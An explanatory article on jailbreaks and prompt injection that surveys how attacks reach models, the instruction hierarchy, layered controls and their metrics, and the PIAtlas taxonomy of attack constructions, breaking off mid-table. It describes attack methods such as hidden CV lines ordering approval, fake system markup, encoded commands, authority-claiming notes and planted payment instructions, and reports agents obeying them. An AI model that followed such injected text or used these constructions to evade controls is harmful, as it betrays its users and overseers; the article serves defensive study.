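# Payload families in jailbreaks and prompt injection, and why one family can defeat several defences

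## Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the controls against them

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Chatbots, email assistants and coding agents run on such models, and anyone who can get text into a model's input can try to attack it. The attacker writes a text meant to produce a result that the model's developer or user does not want, then submits it or plants it somewhere the model will read it. The whole text is the *attack text*, which security writers often call the payload. It contains a *request*, the thing the attacker wants done, and has a *construction*, the way it is written to get the model to comply. Attack texts with the same construction form a *payload family*, even if their requests are quite different.

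Payload families matter because developers usually put several defences, or *controls*, in a row and count on each to stop what the last one missed. If a single construction defeats several of them, together they protect less than their number suggests. The evidence is mixed on how often this happens and whether the shared construction is the reason. To follow that evidence, a reader needs to know what kinds of attack exist and what each control examines.

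### Jailbreak and injection

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers build injections, defines jailbreaks by their target and prompt injections by their method, and notes that neither category contains the other. A jailbreak targets the model's safety training, the stage at which a developer teaches a model to refuse certain requests, such as help with building weapons. In a prompt injection, text from an untrusted source overrides the instructions of the application or its user.

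An attack can be a jailbreak, a prompt injection or both. If someone coaxes a forbidden answer out of a bare model, with no application around it, by asking it to play a kindly grandmother, that is only a jailbreak, because there were no instructions to override. Getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is only an injection, because it breaks the shop's rules but no safety training forbids praising a rival shop. The attack is both when a user of the same bot writes a message that poses as new instructions from the shop and asks for content the model would normally refuse. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) treats jailbreaks that use this kind of impersonation as injections and leaves other jailbreaks aside.

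Usage is looser than these definitions. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI security, complained that people said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Two years later, a Google post still described direct injection as a user jailbreaking a chatbot. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a separate survey of 272 papers on prompt security, counts any attempt to violate the instruction hierarchy as a jailbreak, which includes many prompt injections. A success rate for "jailbreaks" in one paper may therefore include attacks that another paper would classify differently.

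Injections can be classified by *delivery*, the route by which the text reaches the model. In a direct injection the attacker is the user and types the text into the conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives a harmless example in which a customer tells a car dealer's sales bot to disregard its instructions and sell a car for one dollar. In an indirect injection the attacker hides the text in outside material that the system later processes. Google (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invitations as typical hiding places. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's application that scores CVs with a language model. One candidate adds a line, invisible to human readers, that tells the model to approve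 the CV for interview. The victim is the user, a recruiter who has done nothing unusual and may never learn of the attack.

### The order of authority

Developers try to prevent injections by ranking the sources of text. The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* describes the ranking in the most detail.

| Level | Who writes at this level | What prevails over it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in its fixed rules | Nothing |
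| System | OpenAI, in its rules or in system messages | Root |
| Developer | The company that builds the application | Root, system |
| User | The person using the application | Root, system, developer |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as default behaviour | Any level above, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool outputs, web pages, quoted text, the model's earlier replies | Everything; such text counts as information only |

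Researchers usually shorten this ranking to system prompt (the standing instructions that the application supplies before the conversation starts), user message and retrieved data. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets the model up as a maths tutor that gives hints and never full solutions. When a pupil demands the full solution, the model should go on giving hints because the developer outranks the pupil. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, gives an example from the top of the table, in which a user wants help making a bomb and the hard safety rule prevails. Damianakis and Psounis use the ranking to place both kinds of attack, with jailbreaks aimed at the top tier and injections breaking the order somewhere below it. They also note that vendors disagree on details, such as how far a model should trust its own earlier turns.

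The bottom row has an exception, because a higher level can delegate authority to outside text, and people often do this. A user may ask an assistant to carry out the steps on a company wiki page, which gives the page the user's authority. If an intruder has edited the page to call for switching off two-factor authentication, the ranking alone doesn't determine whether the model should comply. OpenAI wants the model to notice that the step looks wrong for an IT department and to ask before carrying it out.

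Developers hope the model has learned this rule, but the underlying system does not enforce it. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that, before the model runs, software joins the system prompt, the user's messages and any retrieved documents into one long sequence of tokens, using a fixed layout called a chat template. Only short markers separate the parts, showing where each begins and ends. The model processes a sentence in a retrieved email through the same mechanism as a sentence from the developer.

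David C compares this with databases, where attackers also once hid commands in data, a technique known as SQL injection. Programmers learned to send the command and the data separately, so the database engine can never run the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next token. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of that kind.

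Ye and colleagues tested whether role markers register inside the model, using *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). To train the probes on the effect of the markers alone, they wrapped each of a set of ordinary web passages in the markers of five different roles. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct markers, the probe gave the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all markers removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in markers that attributed it to the user. The result depended on the style of the writing and hardly at all on the markers. One conversation in one fairly small model is weak evidence by itself, but the paper reports a similar pattern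 in other models. If this holds widely, an attacker who can imitate the style of a trusted source has much of what he needs.

### The controls, in the order a text meets them

Suppose that the recruiter's application has every common control switched on, and the CV with the hidden line arrives.

An *input classifier* is a separate, usually small program that examines incoming text before the main model does and can block it or send it for closer inspection. Some classifiers use statistical features or embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning; Hong and colleagues describe others that try to infer the writer's intent. The crudest look for known phrases, an approach David C warns against because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. Pattern matching can also flag harmless text. When Google searched the web for injections by pattern, most of the hits were research papers,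 blog posts and security articles about injection. An honest CV from a security researcher could easily be flagged for the same reason.

Next, the application *marks the untrusted data*, a technique that Microsoft calls spotlighting. It wraps or alters the CV so that the model can tell where outside material begins and ends. The marks are tokens in the same stream as the CV, used in the hope that the main model will treat the marked part as data. They don't block anything or judge whether the CV contains an attack. David C cites Microsoft's finding that marking makes injection harder, and he says that even simple XML tags can help.

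The main model then processes everything, and two kinds of training affect how it responds. Safety training makes it more likely to refuse harmful requests. Instruction-hierarchy training makes it favour higher-ranked instructions and ignore commands inside data. A model can be strong in one of these behaviours and weak in the other. Approving a job candidate is not harmful content, for example, so safety training gives the model no reason to refuse the hidden line. Ye and colleagues distinguish between a model that resists the line because it has correctly identified it as part of a document and one that resists because the line resembles attacks from its training. Only the first kind of resistance should carry over to wording that the model has never seen. Training on more refusal examples can also lead a model to turn down ordinary requests.

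An *activation probe* can read the model's internal state while the model processes the text. Probes rely on the observation that benign and adversarial prompts often produce separable patterns of activation. A probe can flag a prompt before the model produces any output. It needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an API usually can't use one.

A *language-model judge* is a second model that receives the text, the whole exchange or a proposed action, along with a written question such as whether the document contains commands to the assistant. It returns a verdict, and the application determines how to act on it. Its position among the controls varies, and some developers run it before the main model. In the second stage of Google's web search, Gemini judged whether a suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and human reviewers made the final decision.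 Judges handle context better than a list of phrases does, but each check takes more computation. Like most of the controls before them, judges also read the attacker's words, which is one reason they might fail together.

The *output filter* reads the drafted answer and can withhold or replace it. It suits jailbreaks, where the harm lies in the answer itself and the filter can recognise forbidden content however the attacker obtained it. In the CV example, the answer contains little evidence of the attack, because many honest answers also say that a candidate suits the job.

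The last control is *limits on tool use*. Many systems are now agents, in which the model can call tools to send email, run commands or make payments. Ordinary code can check each proposed call and refuse it without having to recognise an attack. David C favours such fixed limits and repeats a rule from a public exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to the level of the party whose text it is processing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends checking every call against the authorisation of the logged-in user, with human approval for payments and data exports. In the recruiter's case, this would keep a CV from triggering emails but would not prevent the inflated score.

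Attacks can also get past limits on what an agent may access or do. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP. Fogel discussed Meta's "rule of two", which says that an agent working without human approval should have at most two of the following: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. He called the rule a helpful heuristic but said researchers had already shown attacks that work with only two. In some attacks, a list of permitted commands helped the attacker because the agent already had approval for everything the attack needed.

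### Measuring attacks and controls

Researchers score attacks and controls with three rates. *Attack success rate* is the share of attempts in a specified test where the model carries out the attacker's request. *Recall* is the share of attack texts that a detector flags. *False-positive rate* is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags.

Suppose a model receives 100 CVs with hidden commands and 1,000 ordinary ones. Without a detector, it obeys 30 of the hidden commands, so the attack success rate is 30%. An input classifier is then added that flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 20 of the 1,000 ordinary CVs, giving it a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The attack success rate now depends on which ten attacks get through. It is 3% if the model obeys three of them and 10% if it obeys all ten, although recall is 90% in both cases.

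When attacks are rare, even a 2% false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. If one CV in 1,000 carries a hidden command and the recruiter receives 100,000 CVs, the classifier catches 90 of the 100 attacks but also flags 1,998 honest applicants, so only about one flag in 23 is correct.

Attack success rate needs the most care of the three. Hong and colleagues argue that it describes a whole configuration (model, attack, defence, set of requests, and the judge that scores the answers), not just the attack. In their tests of 11 models, a low rate sometimes reflected a model's inability to carry out a garbled request rather than its safety. Giving the judge different information also changed the rate for the same outputs.

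Researchers can test attacks on agents more firmly because they can check whether the agent carried out an action, such as sending an email. Hofer and colleagues ran such tests on 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. They tested an automated method that uses a second language model to draft and revise the attack text, and it succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A method that tunes the text using Qwen3-4B's own gradients reached 24.1%. Against GPT-5, a far stronger model from 2025, the first method succeeded in about 5% of attempts.

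### Injection in deployed systems

Attackers have working exploits against commercial products. Damianakis and Psounis list several that vendors have confirmed. One is EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let an attacker extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything. Another let an attacker run code through GitHub Copilot. New exploits continue to appear. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome.

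Criminals' injections seem less advanced than those researchers can produce. In April 2026 Google reported that malicious injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But most of the injections it found came from pranksters, experimenters and site owners trying to promote their business or keep AI agents away. Hardly anyone had copied the stronger techniques from published research. The problem could be worse than the search suggests, because the archive leaves out most social media and a search for known phrases will miss clever wording. Damianakis and Psounis cite another scan, of 1.2 billion web addresses, which found over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari (2026) also found that injections were established on the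 web, and saw in them a growing conflict between automated readers and the sites they read.

Operators of large deployments do not seem to expect a cure soon. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes such injections as a problem that cannot be solved once and left behind. How much damage an injection does depends mainly on what the model is allowed to do. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Forcepoint rate a browser assistant that only summarises pages as low-risk and one that can send email or make payments as a high-impact target. The researchers found a complete PayPal transaction written out for any agent with payment access. They also found the same injection templates on several unrelated domains, which they read as a sign of organised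 tooling.

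## What makes two attacks members of one family

Researchers use both words in "payload family" in more than one sense. Many security writers call the whole attack text the payload, but Damianakis and Psounis use the word only for the part that states the request. In the CV with the hidden line, the payload in the wide sense is the entire line, including any pretext or formatting the candidate added. In the narrow sense, it is only the words that ask for an interview. "The attacker changed the payload" could therefore mean that the attacker built a new attack or reused the old one with a different request.

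"Family" is also a loose term, and can group attacks by what they ask for, by the tool that generated them or by their construction. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) defines each of the 30 "payload families" in its benchmark as an attack goal together with the check that decides whether the agent achieved it. The paper treats the way the request is presented as a separate variable with five framings, and combines every goal with every framing and 20 tasks to produce 3,000 cases. The 480 training cases combine 24 of the goals with four tasks and all five framings. The other six families are kept for validation and testing, so they introduce new goals but no new framings.

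Other studies name families after the program that produced the texts, which causes problems mainly in tests of detectors. Hong and colleagues deliberately combine several principles, sorting jailbreaks first by the attacker's access to the model, then by where the attack intervenes and its method of search or exploitation. A request wrapped in a story falls under "prompt modification", and text written by an attacking language model falls under "LLM-assisted techniques". If the attacking model wrote the story, the text gets both labels.

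The best way to group attacks depends on the purpose, and a police force might well prefer to sort them by goal. But testing whether the way an attack is written makes several controls fail together requires a grouping that holds the writing constant and lets the request vary. Grouping by goal doesn't do this. If an output filter misses every attack that seeks one kind of forbidden content, the reason might be that it never learned to recognise that content, however the attacker asked for it. Grouping by tool doesn't work either, because one tool can write in many styles and two tools can produce the same style. Construction is also the part of an attack that is easiest to reuse. Once an attacker has a wrapper that works, he can put a new request inside it with almost no effort, and every control that reads the text processes the same wrapper again.

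### Six decisions and six classes

The most detailed account of construction is PIAtlas, the central taxonomy in Damianakis and Psounis's survey. They divide each injection into request, delivery and construction. Delivery covers the channel, the medium (text, image or sound), the order of messages in a conversation and any display trick that hides text from human readers. They also set aside the search method, meaning how the attacker found the text. In the CV, the request is approval for interview, and the delivery is a document with an invisible line. If the line is an order with no pretext or disguise, its construction is a plain command.

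To work out what construction consists of, Damianakis and Psounis hold the request fixed and consider what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply. They describe a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions: what the text means, who it comes from, whether it is an instruction and how it weighs against those already in force, why the model should comply, what circumstances the request is made in, and what form the reply should take. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part gives one class of attack. They offer this as a simplified picture of how models behave and don't claim that a network contains six such steps.

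Suppose an attacker wants an assistant to end its summary of a web page with the word "pineapple". The table describes a typical form of that request for each class.

| Class | Part of the text that changes | What it exploits in the model | The pineapple request in this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Training to follow instructions, and weak separation of instructions from data | A bare command to add the word |
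| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Trust in the format of a conversation | The command sits in markup that imitates a system message |
| Obfuscation | Legibility to inspection | The ability to read forms that checks and safety training seldom cover | The command appears in an encoding |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Susceptibility to social pressure, and trained helpfulness | A prose note claims to come from the user's manager |
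| Scenario framing | The situation | Skill at role play | A story casts the model as a fruit seller who always signs off that way |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Trained response formats, and the tendency to continue what it has begun | The text prescribes the exact last line and rules out any other |

The classes divide into 34 techniques, and the techniques into 131 sub-techniques. Each class is divided by its own criterion. Social engineering techniques differ in the kind of persuasion they use, such as claimed authority, emotional appeal or urgency, and structural spoofing techniques differ in the trusted element the attacker imitates. The sub-techniques are recognisable forms documented in public sources, and Damianakis and Psounis do not claim that the list is complete.

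The list of six classes could change. An attack would justify a new class only if it worked through a part of the text that the present classes miss and could not count as a technique of an existing class. It would also have to recur in at least three independent sources or incidents and need its own kind of defence. Two classes would merge if models turned out to read the parts of the text they cover in a single decision.

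PIAtlas files a fake system tag under structural spoofing and a claim of authority in ordinary prose under social engineering. There is some reason to question this boundary. In probe experiments by Ye and colleagues, style mattered far more than markers, and if models infer a text's source mostly from its style, both attacks may act on the same decision. But other work that Damianakis and Psounis cite found that fake template markers in tool output can override the role hierarchy.

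### Testing for a shared construction

Under Damianakis and Psounis's test, two attacks that make the same request by the same route have a common construction if all six parts match. If the requests differ, the annotator first replaces the words that state each request with a placeholder, then compares what remains. Damianakis and Psounis did this wherever they could separate those words from the rest of the attack.

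A second note, supposedly from the IT department, contains an instruction to write the summary in capital letters. Its sender, wording and request differ from those of the supposed manager's note, but the two notes belong to one family because both claim authority in prose and otherwise leave the command plain. The fake system message contains the same pineapple request as the manager's note and also borrows authority, but it belongs to another family because it does so through markup.

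Suppose the attacker encodes the manager's note. The encoded note gives the same reason to comply but is less legible, so the strict test puts it outside the original family. Yet a model that gives in to claims of authority may well give in to both versions, while a classifier that handles only plain English may catch the original and miss the encoded copy. Whether the two notes belong to one family therefore depends on which system is being studied, the model or the classifier.

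Whether two attacks belong to one family also depends on how finely the families are defined. In 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks, Damianakis and Psounis found 41 combinations of classes but 631 combinations of classes and techniques. Grouping by class would put an appeal to pity in the same family as a claim to be the boss, while grouping by technique would leave about seven templates per family on average, too few to measure much. A claim that "the family" defeated a control therefore means little unless the author specifies which grouping was used.

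Annotators assign classes using a *signature*, a check on the text alone that does not require guessing the attacker's intent. They decode any hidden text first because the other checks need readable words. They assign instruction manipulation last because every injection contains some kind of instruction. Nearly every attack therefore carries that label, so two attacks that share only that class may otherwise have very little in common.

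Boundary rules settle the cases that come up often:

- A fictional purpose is scenario framing, and a purpose in the real world is social engineering.
- A persona given to the model is scenario framing, and a human who claims a role is practising social engineering.
- Arguing the model out of a refusal is social engineering, and simply forbidding one is output coercion.
- Faking what the assistant has already said is structural spoofing, and dictating what it says next is output coercion.
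- Text that a web page hides from human readers is a matter of delivery, but invisible characters that reach the model count as obfuscation.

### Cases that strain the definition

Most real attacks combine several classes. One template in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of attacks on agents, is worded as a message from the user, sits inside a tag that marks it as a notice to the model, and adds a step to the user's task. Damianakis and Psounis therefore label spans, the shortest stretches of text that change one part, so a single attack can have labels for social engineering, structural spoofing and instruction manipulation.

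A researcher can treat the whole combination of constructions in a text as the family, which keeps the groups clean but small, or assign the text to a separate family for each construction, which gives larger groups but makes causes harder to separate. If the AgentDojo template gets past two controls, the tag may explain both failures, or it may explain one while the claim to be the user explains the other. Only tests that vary one ingredient at a time could distinguish these explanations.

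A paraphrased attack can stay in the same family. When the manager becomes "your supervisor" and the sentences change order, all six parts stay the same. But PIAtlas also counts rewording as obfuscation if the instruction keeps its meaning but loses its plain form, for example through slang, euphemism or allusion. Its list of such forms even includes swapping synonyms, so there is no sharp line between an ordinary paraphrase of the command and a disguised one. Researchers who generate variants by automatic paraphrasing could easily produce disguised commands without noticing.

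Translation raises a similar problem. Writing the request in another language is obfuscation, whereas telling the model to translate a passage that contains the request is instruction manipulation. This distinction works if everybody agrees which language counts as plain. In English-language benchmarks it is obviously English, which is overrepresented in the collection that Damianakis and Psounis assembled. But an assistant that serves customers in Portuguese normally receives commands in Portuguese, so a command in English may be the obfuscated one.

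Some programs search automatically for strings that make a model comply, and these strings can look like gibberish. Because a search method is not a construction, the label depends on how the string looks, and it is usually "non-semantic sequence", under obfuscation. This rule is sensible for readable text, since a pretext gets the same label whether a person or a machine wrote it. The label is much less informative for gibberish, because two strings can share it without having any characters in common, and they may affect the model in quite different ways. Damianakis and Psounis regard such strings as working through the same mechanisms as other attacks, but the label by itself is not evidence of that.

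Attacks spread over several messages are the hardest to assign to a family. In PIAtlas the order of turns is part of delivery, and each message gets its own labels. An attacker who gets the model to grant small requests and works up to the real one is using commitment, a social engineering technique. If he splits the request into pieces and sends them separately, he is using fragmentation, a form of obfuscation. If he pastes a conversation with role labels into one message, the construction is structural spoofing, because he invented the turns.

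Hong and colleagues instead give multi-turn attacks their own heading, and separate those that spread the aim over harmless-looking turns from those that escalate step by step. Their grouping shows that the danger may lie in the sequence of messages, which labels on single messages can miss. A control that examines one message at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them because of how the attacker distributed the text, rather than how he worded it.

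### How consistently people can apply the labels

A definition of families is useful only if different labellers sort the same text the same way. Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label 8,663 templates and quote the words behind each label. The first author then labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's labels or the source of each text. The two sets of labels agreed with a *micro-F1* of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. Micro-F1 is twice the number of matching labels across all the texts, divided by the total number of labels in both sets, so 1 means perfect agreement.

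Over the 300 texts, the model assigned 800 class labels and the author assigned 776. The published agreement rates imply that 767 matched, which reproduces the class figure of 2 × 767 / (800 + 776), or 0.97. Instruction manipulation, which almost every text carries, inflates this figure only slightly, since it is still about 0.96 without that class.

Agreement on whole texts is lower. The model and the author chose exactly the same set of classes for 87% of the texts, but exactly the same set of techniques for only 56%. The strict test for a shared construction compares complete sets, so at the technique level nearly half of the texts would change family depending on who labelled them, even though most of their individual labels match. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that findings about single techniques need more caution than findings about classes.

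Obfuscation was among the classes the model and the author disagreed on most. The model found it in 110 texts and the author in 100, and the author did not apply the label in about one in nine of the texts where the model did. The model also found social engineering more often, in 142 texts to the author's 131. The boundary rules worked well. For four pairs of easily confused constructions that the researchers chose beforehand, the model and the author put only two texts on opposite sides of the boundary.

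All these figures compare one model with one person, who also helped to design the taxonomy. No second human labelled the texts, so nobody yet knows how often two outsiders with the same codebook would agree. When the model labelled 64 texts twice, the two runs agreed at 0.99 for classes and 0.97 for techniques. That shows the model is consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes in both runs.

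### Earlier ways of sorting attacks

An early taxonomy, published by Perez and Ribeiro in 2022, grouped prompt injections by goal rather than by construction. Hijacking makes the application do something other than its intended task, and leaking makes it reveal its own prompt. Perez and Ribeiro also assembled their test attacks from reusable blocks, but Damianakis and Psounis consider only two kinds of block, the instructions and the delimiters, to concern construction.

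In 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt asked why safety training fails to stop jailbreaks, and proposed two failure modes. With *competing objectives*, training to be helpful or to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse. With *mismatched generalisation*, a model can understand a kind of input that its safety training never covered. They tested 30 jailbreak methods, most of which they built from these ideas. A failure mode explains why an attack works rather than how it is built, so attacks with different constructions can share one. For instance, an encoded request and a request in a rare language may both succeed because safety training didn't cover that kind of input.

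The organisers of HackAPrompt, a public competition, came closer to a catalogue of constructions in their 2023 analysis. They listed 29 techniques from the literature and the contest, and linked them by relations such as "is a kind of" and "is part of". Damianakis and Psounis call it the historical reference point, but note that its categories overlap, that it has no class for social engineering, and that it predates attacks on agents. In 2024 Zeng and colleagues filled much of the social engineering gap with 40 persuasion techniques from social science. As agents spread, some later schemes again moved away from classifying attacks by their text. One from 2026 arranges attacks by seven stages of an intrusion, and OWASP now sorts them by delivery surface, propagation and encoding.

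Damianakis and Psounis tested whether six classes were enough by going through 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes, including the one by Hong and colleagues. These contained 1,488 categories, of which 779 fitted at least one PIAtlas class. The other 709 described something else, such as a goal, a channel or a stage of attack. None of the categories required a seventh class. Structural spoofing was the least common class in the earlier schemes, and only eight of the 29 in the main comparison had a category for it.

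The exercise is reassuring but not very demanding. The people who designed the classes also decided what fitted them, and they often gave a vague category several possible classes, depending on the example, so only a glaring misfit would have shown up. They call the result evidence, not proof. The evidence would be stronger if researchers with no stake in the taxonomy sorted attacks that appeared after its publication and found that every one fitted a class.

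### The same words in another context

All of these schemes assume that the text is an attack. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, object that the text alone often can't show whether it is one. In one example, a document contains a line telling the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary of the document, the agent should report the line without acting on it, but if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the line is a legitimate order. In another example, an email asks for details of a company's stock market launch, and whether it is an attack depends on whether a colleague or a stranger sent it.

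They therefore classify the injected instruction together with the user's task and the system that processes it. Their taxonomy has nine dimensions with two values each, which gives 512 possible combinations. A property counts as a dimension only if the other dimensions don't already cover it and changing it affects what a defence must observe, where it must act or what it must assume. The information an annotator needs depends on the dimension being labelled.

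| What the annotator mainly needs | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| The injected text | Whether the attack comes in one piece or several; whether a reviewer can understand it without decoding; whether it depends on a condition |
| The text and the user's task | Whether the attack concerns the same topic; whether it changes the agent's actions or only the content; whether it preserves or disrupts the task |
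| The system, usually with the text | Whether the source counts as trusted; whether the user can see the text; whether the attack aims to change the agent's memory or settings |

Six of the nine depend on something outside the text. Even ease of reading depends on the reader, since Chang and colleagues judge it against the language skills and technical background of a specified reviewer. This standard would also settle the Portuguese case, because a command in Portuguese is plain to a reviewer who reads Portuguese.

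The objection is right about what makes something an attack, and membership of a family does not prove malice. The manager's note might really come from the manager. A detector that learned to flag every prose claim of authority would catch the forged notes, but it would also flag many honest ones, raising its false-positive rate. PIAtlas does not claim that membership proves malice, and its definition of an injection already depends on context, because there must be trusted instructions to override. Chang and colleagues describe their scheme as complementary to earlier taxonomies, which they consider useful for organising families of attack techniques.

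The objection does limit how much a family can predict. Chang and colleagues describe two attacks on an agent summarising an unpaid invoice for $500. One tells the agent to pay the invoice, and the other tells it to report the total as $50. Both are plain commands, so they belong to the same family. A defence that fixes in advance which actions the agent may take can stop the payment, which the user never requested. It will probably let the false total through, because the agent was supposed to produce a summary.

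Conversely, a fake system message and a forged note from a manager can have the same request, channel and effect, and therefore the same nine labels, but a defence that strips imitation markup affects only the fake system message. The two schemes also describe some individual attacks differently. In one published case, an attacker hid instructions in a file of agent skills in invisible Unicode characters. Chang and colleagues label the instructions hidden but directly interpretable, because a person can read them once a tool has made them visible. Under PIAtlas's rules, the same characters count as obfuscation.

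Chang and colleagues also ran an experiment to show that their dimensions matter in practice. They took 40 office tasks from AgentDojo, each with an attack, and had a language model rewrite them so that the attack depended on a condition, concerned the user's own topic and changed only content. None of the 40 original attacks succeeded against the model under test, GPT-5.6-Luna, but seven of the 40 new ones did (17.5%). When the researchers added four defences one at a time, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 20%.

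The result shows how much a benchmark can miss when its attacks all relate to the user's task in similar ways. It is weaker evidence that context matters more than construction, because the rewriting model could change the attack text as well as the user's task, and PIAtlas classifies a new condition as a change of construction. The original attacks also made an increase the only possible result.

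How much a text-based family can explain about a defence's failures depends on what the defence examines. An input classifier that receives a retrieved document without the user's task must give the same verdict whether the user wanted a summary of the document or wanted its instructions carried out. If it misses two attacks that make different requests but are constructed in the same way, their shared construction may well be the reason. A check on tool calls examines the proposed action and not the email that prompted it, so it cannot distinguish two attacks from unrelated families that lead to the same call.

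## Which families appear in attack collections

How often each construction appears in a collection of labelled attack texts depends heavily on who wrote them and what the writers were trying to beat. Benchmark designers usually write a few templates and fill them with many requests, while contestants revise an attack until it gets past a particular system. If the two groups favour different constructions, a defence can do well against one group's attacks and poorly against the other's.

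### Two collections

Damianakis and Psounis looked for public prompt-injection datasets released between January 2022 and May 2026. They kept the twenty that anyone could download, that had an MIT licence and that labelled their attacks in some form. Nearly half of the 868,374 records were exact duplicates, and one dataset's 321,888 rows held only 4,190 distinct texts. The remaining 444,498 distinct attack instructions make up PICorpus.

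About 94% of PICorpus comes from contests and online games, in which players try, for example, to get a model to reveal a secret. Some of these entries are not attacks. A count over the whole corpus would therefore mostly describe a few games, so Damianakis and Psounis labelled two smaller sets. The curated set contains all 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks. A template is an attack text with a placeholder where the request would go. The contest set is a random sample of 4,000 templates from the LLMail-Inject competition. Together, these 8,663 templates make up about 2% of the corpus.

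*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that simulated an email assistant with a tool for sending mail. Each entrant wrote the subject and body of one email. A simulated user then made a fixed request, and the entrant won if the assistant sent an unauthorised message with the right content to a set address. The four levels differed in what the user asked and in how the attacker's email reached the model.

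| Level | The user's request | The attacker's email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise the two latest emails | Always included, in last place |
| 2 | Summarise the ten latest emails | Always included, in the middle |
| 3 | Answer a question about a named project | Included only if a search ranks it among the ten most relevant |
| 4 | Answer a question about a budget | As in level 3, and the message sent must contain a profit forecast from another email |

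At each level, entrants faced one of five defences: spotlighting, a commercial text classifier from Microsoft, a language-model judge, a probe called TaskTracker, or all four at once. TaskTracker compares the model's activations before and after it reads the emails to look for signs that the task has changed. Each level also used one of two target models, Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini, and there were 40 combinations in all.

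The organisers published how each defence worked but withheld the system prompt, the exact delimiters and the name of the email tool. After every submission, entrants learned whether the email had reached the model, whether it had escaped detection, whether the assistant had called the tool, and whether the recipient and content were correct, but they never saw the assistant's reply. Failed attempts carried no penalty, and the prizes rewarded teams for solving hard combinations early.

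The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions. The organisers then strengthened the defences and reopened the first two levels for five weeks in March and April. They removed special tokens from the emails and added a blocklist of sentences from successful attacks. A language model paraphrased each blocked sentence, and the system rejected new sentences that were about as close to the original as the paraphrases were, so entrants could no longer win by slightly rewording an old attack. Across both phases, 839 participants submitted 208,095 distinct prompts.

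### How constructions combine

The typical curated template belongs to two of the six classes and uses three techniques. About 38% belong to a single class and 77% to one or two, and none belongs to more than five. Obfuscation and output coercion (dictating the form of the reply) almost never appear alone. Only four of the 252 obfuscation templates and three of the 391 output coercion templates belong to no other class.

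Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers use a small set of combinations, and they list the five most frequent pairs. The three largest are less informative than the other two because they all include instruction manipulation, which appears in 99% of templates and so occurs with every other family. Social engineering occurs with scenario framing in 482 templates, about two and a half times as many as expected by chance. Most of these probably come from BrowseSafe, a benchmark for browser agents that supplies nearly 90% of the templates with scenario framing. Structural spoofing and social engineering occur together in 428 templates, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

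Agent Security Bench (ASB) also affects the averages. It combines five wrappers with 400 tool names to make 2,000 templates, or 43% of the curated set, and each belongs to at most two classes. The published counts imply that removing ASB would lower the share of templates with a single class from 38% to about 22%, and the share with one or two from 77% to about 59%. The median would still be two classes. The number of test cases in a benchmark can therefore be a poor measure of how varied its attacks are. Abdelnabi and colleagues make the same point about BIPIA, which builds about 35,000 cases from 50 templates.

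Contest entries combine more. Only 4% belong to a single class, and 77% belong to three or more.

Combinations are a problem for benchmarks that put each attack in only one category. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) requires this for a planned jailbreak benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The rule makes success rates per category easy to compute and compare between releases, but it excludes prompts that mix several techniques without a clearly dominant one. The benchmark does not cover indirect injections, but if someone applied the rule to the contest entries, a large share might not clearly fit any one category.

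### Benchmark templates and contest entries

The table gives the percentage of templates in each class for six of the thirteen benchmarks, the whole curated set and the contest sample. It omits instruction manipulation, which appears in nearly every template in each of them.

| Source | Templates | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
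| ASB | 2,000 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BrowseSafe | 1,079 | 33 | 5 | 82 | 51 | 5 |
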